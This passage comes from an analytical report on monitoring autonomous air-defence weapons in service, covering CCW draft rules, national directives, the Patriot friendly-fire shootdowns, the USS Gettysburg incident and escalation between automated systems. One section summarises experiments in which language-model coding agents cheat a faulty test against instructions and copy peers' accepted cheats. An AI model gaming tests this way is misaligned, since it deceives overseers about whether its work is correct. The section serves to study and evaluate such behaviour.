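The paragraph on testing comes closest to giving a reason to collect data from an unmodified weapon. Under the December draft, states should ensure that people understand what the weapon can and cannot do, and what effects to expect in different circumstances. If the battery's reviewers expected two errors a month and the crews see ten, the ministry does not understand its weapon. However, the draft listed testing, guidance and training as the ways to gain this understanding, and omitted observation in service. The revised draft required only that the weapon's capabilities *can be* understood, because the Chair accepted that actual understanding is difficult to guarantee. A ministry could meet that standard even if nobody had studied the weapon since its release, as long as it was possible to do so.

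Delegates spent much more time on what counts as a realistic test. The Chair said the drafters had limited the text to simulations so that no battlefield would become a testing ground. Ireland replied that purely virtual simulations would not be enough, and Ukraine wanted them to reproduce the actual circumstances of use. The ICRC proposed simulations representative of the expected environment "to the extent feasible". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, thinks realistic simulations can indicate how simpler, deterministic systems will behave but doubts they can do so for complicated weapons.

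The worry about battlefield testing is sound, but it should not count against monitoring, because recording what an approved weapon does is very different from trying out an unproven one on people. If simulations are as limited as Stop Killer Robots believes, records of how weapons behave in service become more valuable, although the coalition would rather keep such complex weapons out of use.

Another sub-paragraph required the weapon's operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Traceability is the most useful of the four for monitoring. A speaker from Nottingham University proposed defining it as "recording, retaining, and reconstructing" a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Under that definition, the battery would have to log every track and decision, though nobody would have to read the log until something went wrong. Pakistan argued that nobody could investigate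 an incident without traceability. The United States and Israel preferred to delete the sub-paragraph, and India had reservations about "traceable" and "explainable" because neither is a term of the law of armed conflict. The Chair dropped "explainable" from the revised draft but kept the other three.

The December draft also required states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may involve violations of the law. Russia called this interference in internal affairs and suggested that states merely be "encouraged" to have them. The United States objected more narrowly that the draft turned good practice into an obligation, and proposed replacing "must" with "need to". Britain and South Korea agreed, Panama wanted to keep "must", and Russia rejected the compromise. Pakistan and Ukraine thought the duty to investigate was already customary law.

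Even if it said "must", this provision would not cover most of what the battery's crews have seen. If the classifier marks a flying club's aircraft as a drone and the supervisor halts the engagement, nobody is hurt and there is probably no violation to investigate. But ten such errors a month would be the best available warning of a disaster.

Quotations from the drafts may not match the final wording. A week after the adoption, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. A lawyer who wants to rely on traceability or the incident clause should check the wording in the adopted report.

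### Who wanted the measures to bind

Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements do not create new legal obligations or expand existing ones. It took "must" to refer to duties a state already has, denied that the wording reflected settled customary law, and called the text "a technical reference". It also said that nothing in the report should require sharing source code or training data. This reservation is probably aimed at demands from other states, and it would not prevent a ministry from requiring access to fault logs in its own contracts.

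Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It accepts that humans must control these weapons but wants each state to choose how. The United States was willing to work with most of the concepts in the paragraphs on testing and bias if the text tied each concept to a rule of the law of armed conflict. It argued that no rule of that law requires a state to understand a weapon in the abstract.

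Switzerland asked in response how a state can comply with the law if it cannot anticipate what its weapon will do. For this battery, the Swiss argument is better because the commander's duty to take precautions already depends on knowing how the classifier behaves. The American demand for a link to the law is therefore easy to meet, and meeting it might have produced a more useful clause that told states which facts they need for which decision.

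Ireland objected to cutting each paragraph down to existing law, which it called "a floor, not a ceiling". Ireland and the ICRC both cited as a precedent the CCW's own Amended Protocol II on mines and booby traps, which contains design specifications that the general law does not. Article 5 of that protocol also requires military personnel to monitor certain minefields, though to keep civilians out rather than to check how well the mines work. States have thus accepted continuing duties for weapons already in place when the danger was specific enough.

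Support for a binding treaty was broad. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 66 parties to the CCW. Austria wanted an immediate negotiating mandate and warned that another round of deliberation alone would solve nothing. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to begin negotiations in 2027.

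Yet supporters of a treaty do not necessarily support a duty to monitor. The ICRC paper identifies two provisions to add to the July draft, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It does not ask for a duty to monitor weapons in service. The paper does call the testing and predictability requirements essential, and the ICRC may have thought that these covered monitoring. Even so, resistance from Russia and the United States does not fully explain why the duty is missing, because one of the most committed advocates of new rules did not ask for it.

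The experts recommended that the CCW's Review Conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026, endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the group's work should continue. The New Indian Express reported that in November countries opened a path towards an international agreement, which could still include a clause on monitoring. For now, the ministry can cite the September elements as evidence of what governments were willing to say jointly, but the elements do not oblige it to collect anything.

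### The 2023 Political Declaration

The word missing from the December draft appears in an older document, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. By late 2024 more than 50 states had endorsed it, but Russia and China had not. The declaration is not legally binding and uses "should" throughout.

Under one of its measures, states should subject military AI to rigorous testing and assurance across its entire life cycle. For systems that learn or update continuously while in use, states should also ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded, through processes such as monitoring". For example, if a classifier adjusts itself to each month's tracks, the version in service in June is no longer the one that engineers tested in January, and a safety feature that worked then may have stopped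 working without anyone deciding to change it.

Under the December draft in Geneva, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This restriction is compatible with monitoring, since a state can forbid a weapon to widen its own list of targets and still monitor the learning it allows.

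The invented battery's classifier does not learn in service, so the sentence on monitoring probably does not apply to it. Calling the radar maker's six-monthly software releases "continuous updating" would stretch the phrase. A more relevant measure in the declaration is that states should have safeguards against failures, including the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. This applies whether or not the system learns, and a state that never checks its weapon's behaviour will detect only the most obvious failures. The declaration does not specify who should check, how often, or how bad the behaviour must be before someone switches the weapon off.

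### National rules in three countries

A national directive can be more specific than a diplomatic text because it applies to people who must follow orders. The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the department reissued in January 2023. In a 2026 article, Tan argues against overhauling the department's definitions, so a programme office should check that it is using the current text.

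In the 2023 version, the clearest duty after the initial operational tests is to test further changes to the weapon. The responsible military department must include regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to see whether new software has broken something that used to work. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation assesses whether the weapons under that office's oversight were tested rigorously enough. If a regression test shows that an update has damaged a safety feature, the update is not ready for release. Regression testing suits the radar's new software well, but a classifier that has always confused light aircraft with drones could pass every regression test because it has not got worse.

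The directive also requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts some weapons that operate under human supervision, including those that defend occupied installations by intercepting sudden or massed attacks. An American version of the invented battery would probably be exempt. The exemption is understandable, since militaries have long used such defences and their targets are mostly missiles and drones, but it means that no senior reviewer would have asked how anyone planned to monitor this battery beside its town.

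The United Kingdom's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, applies to AI throughout the armed forces and the Ministry of Defence, including in weapons. The ministry published the first part, the directive itself, in November 2024. The directive treats dependability as a concern throughout an AI system's life, including while it is in use. It makes a Responsible AI Senior Officer in each major defence organisation answerable for how that organisation applies the rules. If the battery were British, the supervisors could report their record of ten errors a month to that officer. But because the directive covers everything from office software to missiles, it cannot set the error rate at which a particular battery must stop firing. The programme team has to choose that figure, preferably before release, when nobody is yet under pressure to excuse the errors.

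Australia described its "system of control" to the Geneva experts in a 2019 working paper. The controls start with the legal framework and the weapon's design, continue through testing, training and the orders for a particular operation, and end with an evaluation by the armed forces after the weapon has been used. The armed forces can use what they learn to change earlier controls, such as the training or the limits on use. Of the three national approaches, this one fits the battery best, because the evaluation covers what the weapon did, whether or not anyone has modified it. The Australian guide that Buchan cites similarly extends legal review to in-service use.

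The Australian approach has two weaknesses. The working paper describes a practice to other governments but is not an order. An evaluation after each action can also miss a pattern that develops slowly, unless someone compares the year's 200 engagements.

### The rule for civilian systems

European civilian law is much more explicit. The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, to monitor it after sale. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. If the system fails to meet them, the provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Organisations that use such systems must monitor how they operate and inform the provider of risks. Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities.

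None of this applies to the battery, because the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For civilian providers, most of the high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed in the Act and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Changes to the timetable do not affect the military exclusion, but a civilian provider should check which date applies to it.

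The exclusion is defensible because defence remains largely a national responsibility in the EU, and a public authority that received fault reports on an air-defence battery would hold a list of its weaknesses. But secrecy is no reason not to collect the data, since the ministry could keep them internal. It could adopt the civilian sequence by order, with a named office to collect the data, a standard to compare them with, and a duty to restrict or withdraw the battery if it falls short. It could also adopt a less noticed provision that requires a provider's monitoring to include, where relevant, an analysis of how the system interacts with other AI systems. For the battery, this would mean examining the classifier together with the radar that feeds it and the neighbouring battery that reports tracks to it.

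## Finding out how the component systems affect one another

Engineers can start examining the classifier, the radar and the neighbouring battery together on paper, before anyone switches the weapon on. For every connection, they can write down what one part sends, what the other receives and what the receiver's designers assumed about it. This map costs far less than a live firing and helps testers choose which combinations to try on the range.

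### Mapping the connections

The map for the invented battery covers its six component systems and the human supervisor. The table lists the connections that matter most for a mistaken launch.

| Connection | What it carries | What the receiver assumes | How the assumption can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar to classifier | Each track's position, speed and path | Updates arrive often | Jamming makes them sparse |
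| Interrogator to controller | A friendly reply, or none | Friendly aircraft have working transponders | A transponder has lost power |
| Classifier to controller | A category, such as "drone" | The category is as reliable as it was in tests | The track was incomplete |
| Data link to controller | A neighbour's tracks | The neighbour detected the object with its own radar | The neighbour is repeating this battery's report |
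| Controller to supervisor | Symbols on a display | The supervisor has time to check them | The launch is seconds away |
| Supervisor to controller | An order to halt, or silence | Silence means consent | The supervisor has not noticed |

Designers may build assumptions into a machine without realising it. The radar's maker knows how often a jammed radar updates its tracks, and the classifier's maker knows how often the software needs a track update, but the two may never have compared figures. Engineers from both companies should therefore draw up the map together, with someone who has operated such a battery.

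For each connection, they then ask what happens if the message is late, missing, wrong, or right but misread. If a reply to the interrogator is late, the controller may already have added the aircraft to its list of targets. If no reply comes, the interrogator may have the wrong codes, but the controller receives the same result as when an aircraft does not answer. If a friendly aircraft flying close to a drone replies, the battery may wrongly mark the drone as friendly. Even when "no reply" is accurate, the controller may misread it as proof that the object is hostile.

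The exercise often leads to a simple fix. Here, the interrogator could report its condition along with the result, using separate messages for "no reply" and "unable to send query". The controller's rules could then forbid an automatic launch whenever the interrogator was unable to send a query.

Conn and colleagues propose something similar, a register of each weapon's autonomous capabilities, kept by the weapon's developer. Each capability's entry would list its internal components, such as code and sensors, its external ones, such as networks and users' inputs, and any new risks that arise from pairing it with other capabilities in the same weapon. People responsible for the weapon could consult and update the register throughout the weapon's life. The register is a good place to keep the map, but a programme office would need to add an entry for each connection.

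### Treating accidents as failures of control

A map can produce hundreds of questions, and engineers need a way to decide which ones bear on safety. The best-known method comes from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, who in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) treats accidents as failures of control rather than of parts. She starts from what the system must never do and asks why the controls that should prevent it might be inadequate. Older methods usually start from how each part can break. They would tend to miss the case in which a jammed radar and a classifier together misidentify a light aircraft as a drone, because both are still within their specifications.

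Analysts using the method begin by naming the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that lead to them. For the battery, one loss is the deaths of people in a crewed aircraft, and the hazard is the battery engaging that aircraft. They then draw the control structure, in which the commander sets limits, the supervisor can halt an engagement, the controller orders the launch, and the sensors report back. Next, they ask when giving or withholding each command would be unsafe. A launch is unsafe if the target is a crewed aircraft or if the command comes before the interrogator has had time to get a reply. Failing to launch is unsafe if a drone is about to hit the base. For a command that continues over time, such as guiding an interceptor, they also ask what happens if it stops too soon or goes on too long.

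The last step is to work out why a controller might give the unsafe command. According to Leveson, every controller, human or machine, acts on a model of whatever it controls, and accidents happen when the model no longer matches reality. The battery's controller launches at the light aircraft because its record identifies the aircraft as a drone. The analysts trace that record back through the classifier to the sparse track and the jammed radar, and may write a new requirement that the controller must not launch automatically at anything tracked while the radar was degraded. Testers can check whether the battery meets this requirement.

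The method doesn't estimate how often a scenario will occur, and it covers only the scenarios analysts think of. In the Lieber Institute's *Implications of Emergent Behavior for Ethical AI Principles for Defense* (2022), Daniel Trusilo expects complex military AI to show "emergent behavior", which arises from interactions between parts and is hard to predict from the parts alone. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Scharre writes that a complex weapon has too many possible interactions to verify them all.

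The classic explanation of why some of these failures will get through comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, leaving little time to notice a mistake and stop. Scharre applies this to autonomous weapons and concludes that militaries can reduce the risk of accidents but never eliminate it.

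Leveson's approach is more hopeful, since it assumes that designers can find and control many dangerous interactions. A programme office can use both approaches. It should find the interactions it can, then loosen the coupling to protect against the rest, for example by making the controller wait ten seconds before firing at a slow track. However, waiting uses up time that a crew may need to engage a real threat. In the 2003 Iraq war, crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage one type of short-range Iraqi missile, according to a report by the US Army's air-defence command summarised in the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*.

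### Mismatched assumptions and the loss of a Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot is an air-defence system with a radar, a control station and launchers, much like the invented battery. In its automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, but in this case the crew launched the missile. The UK Ministry of Defence's official summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), lists eight contributory factors, including several mismatched assumptions.

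The crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met those criteria as it began its descent. The RAF board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq. The software had apparently applied its criteria correctly, but they did not suit airspace full of friendly aircraft.

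One of the criteria was the lack of a friend-or-foe reply. The battery's interrogator was working in Mode 4, the encrypted form of the challenge, but the Tornado did not reply. The board concluded that the aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply. Ground crew had checked the transponder before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but some power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning. Procedures existed for aircraft with a failed transponder, but a crew could follow them only if they knew about the failure.

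The battery could also have challenged the aircraft in Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board counted this as another contributory factor. The codes might not have saved the Tornado, because both modes shared a power supply and a complete loss of power would presumably have disabled them both. A designer would therefore have been wrong to count them as independent safeguards.

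The battery also had little information from elsewhere, because its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States and it reached its battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The board believed the crew would have been more likely to recognise the track as friendly with a wider view of the airspace. The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

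*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports a narrower explanation from US Central Command, whose officials attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. Both accounts can be true, but the British one is more useful for preventing another accident. It also lists the criteria, the training, the routes and the missing link to headquarters, which a better transponder would not address. The commander who reviewed the British board's work added two recommendations about the connection between the systems. Every aircraft should exchange a challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off, and the cockpit warning should cover every way the transponder can fail.

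A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war and that many training exercises had already shown the problem. The task force was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a robust fix. It also pointed out that a rare fault can have many chances to occur. With 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot units, the units may have had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. In two million observations, a fatal combination with odds of one in a million would be expected to occur twice.

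### Lost uncertainty and a shared cause in the loss of an F/A-18

On 2 April, ten days after the Tornado was shot down, Patriot missiles brought down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time several units had compared what they saw, which made matters worse.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's summary of the events. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which also labelled its path a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front detected the jet, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery. The reports seemed to corroborate one another, and operators at all three sites became "increasingly confident" that they were tracking the same hostile missile.

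Confidence can grow in this way when a message leaves out how uncertain the identification is. Suppose the invented battery's classifier gives a track a 60% chance of being a drone and a 40% chance of being a light aircraft. If the data link can carry only the word "drone", the neighbouring battery cannot tell this guess from a near certainty, which is enough to start the loop of false confirmation between the two. The message should therefore include the probability and identify the sensor that produced it, so that a battery does not mistake its own report for another source's.

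Even separate sensors can make the same mistake for the same reason. Suppose two radars each mistake an aircraft for a missile on one track in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about the same track only once in a million. But if one in ten of the first radar's mistakes has a cause that also deceives the second, both will be wrong about once in 10,000, a hundred times as often. An engineer who multiplies the two error rates without looking for a shared cause will greatly overestimate the protection that a second radar provides.

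In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Postol suggests what the shared cause in Iraq may have been. A radar measures distance by timing an echo. If a pulse from a second, similar radar bounces off the same aircraft and reaches the first radar slightly later than its own echo, the first radar can register a false object, or "ghost", farther away. Radio waves travel 30 kilometres in 0.1 milliseconds, and the radar halves that distance because its own pulses travel out and back, so a delay of that length puts the ghost 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft. At certain altitudes and distances between the radars, the ghost appears to fly and descend like a ballistic missile.

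On this theory, a false missile track can appear even if neither radar is faulty, and a neighbouring radar may help create the track that its own crew then appears to confirm. Postol rightly calls this a guess in his title, and Central Command's summary did not explain the misidentification. Other evidence does point to some kind of interference. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004) quotes the television reporter Robert Riggs, who found that ghost missile tracks had appeared on Patriot radars hundreds of times before and during the invasion. According to the Arms Control Association, the Army command considered in its report that interference between electronic signals could have contributed to the shootdown. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the accidents, attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar.

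*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives a different account of the launch. Central Command's summary described an order from the command centre to launch two missiles. According to Hawley, nobody meant to fire. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that the batteries could stay in automatic mode without engaging anything until someone took a second look. When the false missile appeared, the officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer wanted only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher that became ready fired. There was no missile to hit, and the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18.

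The two versions are hard to reconcile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that investigators found a violation of standard launch procedures but that the public summary gave no details. If Hawley is right, the launch clearly shows how a message can be right but misread. In his account, "ready" was a sensible order from an officer who believed that a separate decision to fire would follow, but for a battery in automatic mode it was an order to fire. The standby rule had loosened the coupling, as Perrow's theory would recommend, but a one-word order could remove all the slack at once. A hazard analysis of the new rule could have caught this by checking what each change of launcher state would do in each engagement mode.

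### Late data, duplicated tracks and the USS *Gettysburg*

Late messages can also cause errors. A light aircraft flying at 60 metres a second moves 300 metres in five seconds. If a neighbour's report reaches the invented battery five seconds late without an accurate time stamp, the aircraft appears in two places. If the software treats only reports less than 200 metres apart as one object, it will create two tracks for the aircraft, and the friendly reply may attach to only one. The other track will look like an intruder because it has no reply and no flight plan. If the limit were larger, the software might instead merge a drone with a nearby friendly aircraft and mark both as friendly.

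Some timing errors grow slowly. The AI Incident Database reproduces the findings of a 1992 US government report on a Patriot battery that failed to intercept a Scud missile at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A software problem made the battery's tracking calculation less accurate the longer the system ran. An hour-long test might not reveal such a fault, so the map should record how long each part can run before someone must restart it or correct its clock.

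Air-defence systems in the 2003 war were seriously weak at matching tracks, which means agreeing on which tracks are the same object. The Defense Science Board found that the communication links and the ability to match tracks from different kinds of sensor were "simply not there", although people tend to assume that these systems routinely exchange data and match tracks. It also found that a Patriot battery could be very much alone on the battlefield. Riggs reported that some crews had only malfunctioning mobile phones for asking other batteries whether a target was real.

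More than twenty years later, the US Navy had similar problems at sea. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 that was about to land on the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. A second missile narrowly missed another jet. People ordered the engagement, so no autonomous weapon chose the target. The Navy's investigation held the ship's commanding officer responsible and found that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available.

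The investigation, which TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes at length, also found that the linked systems supplying that information were in poor condition. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share tracks, had worked badly for weeks and dropped out repeatedly in the days and hours before the engagement. The friend-or-foe system failed intermittently in several ways. Sometimes it displayed old data, and sometimes its replies did not match the tracks in the network that combines radar data from different ships. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the engagement so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead had problems with its radar.

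Nobody had made sure that the people on duty knew about the faults. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had taken over while the jets were returning and did not know the friend-or-foe system was malfunctioning. Their screens showed the jets as unknown contacts. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the strike group had left the system's repeated failures essentially unaddressed. The commanding officer was therefore faced with unidentified aircraft instead of a warning about the equipment, just as the Patriot crew had taken the Tornado's dead transponder as a sign of hostility.

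A Navy officer told reporters that the friend-or-foe problem extended well beyond the *Gettysburg* to other ships, and that the Navy was having the software fixed. This is another reason to pool fault reports from every ship or battery that uses the same software.

### The supervisor as part of the system

Militaries often rely on a human supervisor to catch the machines' errors. But the supervisor of the invented battery sees only a symbol that combines the outputs of the radar, classifier and data link, so if these share an error, the supervisor is likely to make it too. The controller's designers may also have accepted a higher error rate because a person would be watching, while that person may watch less closely because the controller passed its tests.

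Patriot's history suggests how easily this happens. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reviews how the Army dealt with human performance while developing the system. A series of operational tests showed that the automatic software sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers did not fully correct the problem, and the operators' training did not cover it. Instead, the Army taught crews to react quickly and trust the system without question. Two of the 11 Patriot engagements by US units in the 2003 war were against friendly aircraft.

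The Defense Science Board similarly found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 friendly flights. The board recommended more operator oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because none of the missiles engaged caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

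Hawley doubts that more oversight will be enough. People are poor at watching a reliable machine for hours and then taking over within seconds. A general who asked for a study of the accidents described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley also argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. But a crew that distrusts the machine may hold back the only defence fast enough to work in a mass attack. Hawley therefore wants crews to use difficult cases to learn when to trust the system and when to check it more closely.

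Some repairs after 2003 concerned the connections between component systems. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) mentions satellite radios that gave battalions a better link to higher headquarters, and software that classified objects and matched tracks better. Hawley reports that the Army also began teaching crews to question the system's classifications. Similar incidents still occurred in tests of later software, especially when events did not follow the script.

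A button marked "halt" is therefore weak evidence that a human controls the invented battery. The display should show the supervisor why the controller classified a track as hostile, which sensors contributed and which of them are degraded. Testers should also measure how often real crews, late in a shift, stop a launch they ought to stop. If a crew catches only three of ten planted errors, analysts should use that figure in the safety analysis rather than assume the supervisor will intervene.

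### AI agents that copy one another

The systems in these accidents passed one another bad data. Newer AI systems can also change their behaviour after seeing what other AI systems have done. The clearest evidence is in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Vaid preregistered each experiment, fixing its design and predictions before running it. The results come from language models that wrote computer programs, not from weapons.

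Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was faulty, so that every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail, or report the fault. Some agents cheated instead, for example by writing a program that returned the answer the faulty test expected. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of their teammates' programs, each labelled "accepted" or "rejected" by an automatic check. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

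Catching a cheat gave limited protection against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. More agents cheated when an honest agent's warning came after the cheat had been recorded as accepted (82%) than when the cheat was unlabelled (20%). In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

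Some agents cheated before they had seen an example of cheating. When the team's instructions included a statement that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. A follow-up experiment traced this to that statement. Among single agents that read it, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not read it. A harmless-looking description of how one part of a system judges another's work was enough to change the agents' behavior.

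These percentages don't show how often a weapon will fail. The invented battery's classifier sorts radar tracks and doesn't read neighbouring systems' work or look for ways to pass a test. All the tasks were programming problems, most of the experiments used a single model, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Models also behaved very differently from one another. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The results would apply more directly to a military system in which several language-model agents plan missions or assess targets from a shared record.

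The experiments cast doubt on a common safety argument, that a system tested alone will behave the same way in a group of copies. The agents' models were the same in the solitary and team conditions, but their behaviour changed. Vaid recommends evaluating agents while they can see one another's graded work. A comparable test for the battery would feed it mistaken "hostile" tracks from a neighbour and measure how often it adopts them. The testers should then withdraw the tracks and check whether the battery drops them, because a correction may not undo the effect of the original message. In Vaid's experiments, a note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

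## Allowing for the other side's autonomous systems

An opposing system is harder to allow for than an untested component, because testing the invented battery against the drones that will attack it would need the opponent's cooperation. Opponents also want the weapon to fail. Scharre contrasts this with nuclear power plants and spacecraft, where everyone involved is trying to make the system work safely. An enemy may hack a weapon, feed it false data or exploit its predictable behaviour. If both sides published the rules their weapons follow, the weapons would be less likely to provoke one another by accident, but each side would also learn how to beat the other's weapons, as it would from a joint test.

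### Opponents who adapt

Suppose the battery stops 99% of fast drones but only 60% of slow ones, because its classifier mistakes some of them for birds. In a test where one drone in ten is slow, it stops about 95%. The attackers then notice that slow drones get through more often, so they stop sending fast ones. The battery now stops 60%, although none of its parts has changed and the test result was correct for the mix of drones tested. The attackers can find this weakness without knowing anything about the classifier, just by seeing which drones reach the base.

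Retraining the classifier on slow drones would help until the attackers changed tactics. Recordings of last month's attacks show how the drones flew against the battery as it was then, so they are a weaker guide to next month's attacks than an engineer used to studying weather or birds might expect.

Attackers can also adapt to exploit a rule that protects civilians. If the controller holds fire whenever a track might be a crewed aircraft, the attackers have a reason to make their drones fly like light aircraft. If they did, the ministry would have to accept more hits on the base or relax the rule that protects the flying club, and relaxing it could undermine the legal review.

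The other side may use software for some of its deception. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* describes a report by the American research institute RAND on "fog of war machines", AI systems that would hide forces from an enemy, for instance by directing swarms of autonomous decoys. Such systems could fill the sky with tracks designed to confuse the classifier.

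### How two moderate responses escalate

Even without deception, two weapons that react to each other can produce a result that neither designer intended. In the simplest model, side A answers each action with one 1.2 times as strong, and side B answers with one 0.9 times as strong. Strength could mean the number of weapons fired or the power of a jammer. If B begins with an action of strength 10, A answers with 12 and B replies with 10.8. Each full round therefore multiplies the strength of B's action by 1.2 × 0.9, or 1.08.

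After *n* rounds, the exchange is 1.08ⁿ times its original strength. It has roughly doubled after 10 rounds and grown about a hundredfold after 60, which takes a minute at one round a second.

An ordinary test would miss this growth. If a scripted opponent attacks A at strength 10 sixty times in a row, A answers with 12 every time, and the testers see no escalation. B looks even safer, because it answers each attack with 9. Replaying a recording of real attacks would miss the growth too, because the recorded attacks don't change in response to the weapon. The growth appears only if testers use each side's output as the other side's next input.

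The result reverses when the two multipliers have a product below 1.

| A's multiplier | B's multiplier | Product | Strength after 10 rounds | Strength after 60 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.08 | 2.2 times the original | 101 times |
| 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.90 times | 0.55 times |
| 1.1 | 0.95 | 1.045 | 1.6 times | 14 times |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.35 times | 0.002 times |

Side A can respond somewhat more strongly than B attacked and the exchange will still fade, as long as A's multiplier stays below 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11. But that limit depends on B's multiplier, which A does not know. If B's programmers raise it from 0.9 to 0.95, A's previously safe setting of 1.1 makes the attacks grow fourteenfold in 60 rounds.

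Overestimating the other side's actions has the same effect as a larger multiplier. Suppose both sides have orders to answer exactly in kind, but each overestimates the other's actions by 5%. Each round multiplies the strength of the exchange by 1.05 × 1.05, or about 1.10. It doubles in about seven rounds, even though both commanders could truthfully report that they had ordered a proportionate response.

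Real weapons do not take strict turns, their responses vary, and a single number cannot describe the strength of an attack. The model also leaves out that people may intervene and that ammunition runs out, which can matter more than the growth itself. Suppose the battery has 40 interceptors and fires 12 at the first 10 drones, because two need a second shot. The opposing software sends nine more drones for every ten interceptors it detects. After three rounds, the battery has about one interceptor left. The exchange is never close to a hundred times its original size, but the base is almost defenceless. Drones also take minutes to arrive, so one-second rounds are more plausible for jamming and other electronic exchanges. The model can help show whether an exchange will tend to grow or fade, but it cannot predict how large a real one would become.

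### A book for $23 million

The same arithmetic once set the price of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, recounts that when a colleague tried to buy it, used copies on Amazon started at $35.54 and the cheaper of two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

Both sellers were using pricing programs. Eisen, quoted in The Register (2011), explains that one seller, profnath, set its price once a day at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each daily cycle therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.268, an increase of almost 27%.

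The figures fit the model closely. When profnath was charging $1.73 million, bordeebook's rule gave a price of about $2.2 million. Ten more rounds raise that to $23.7 million. Starting from the price of a used copy, the spiral would have taken about eight weeks to reach that level.

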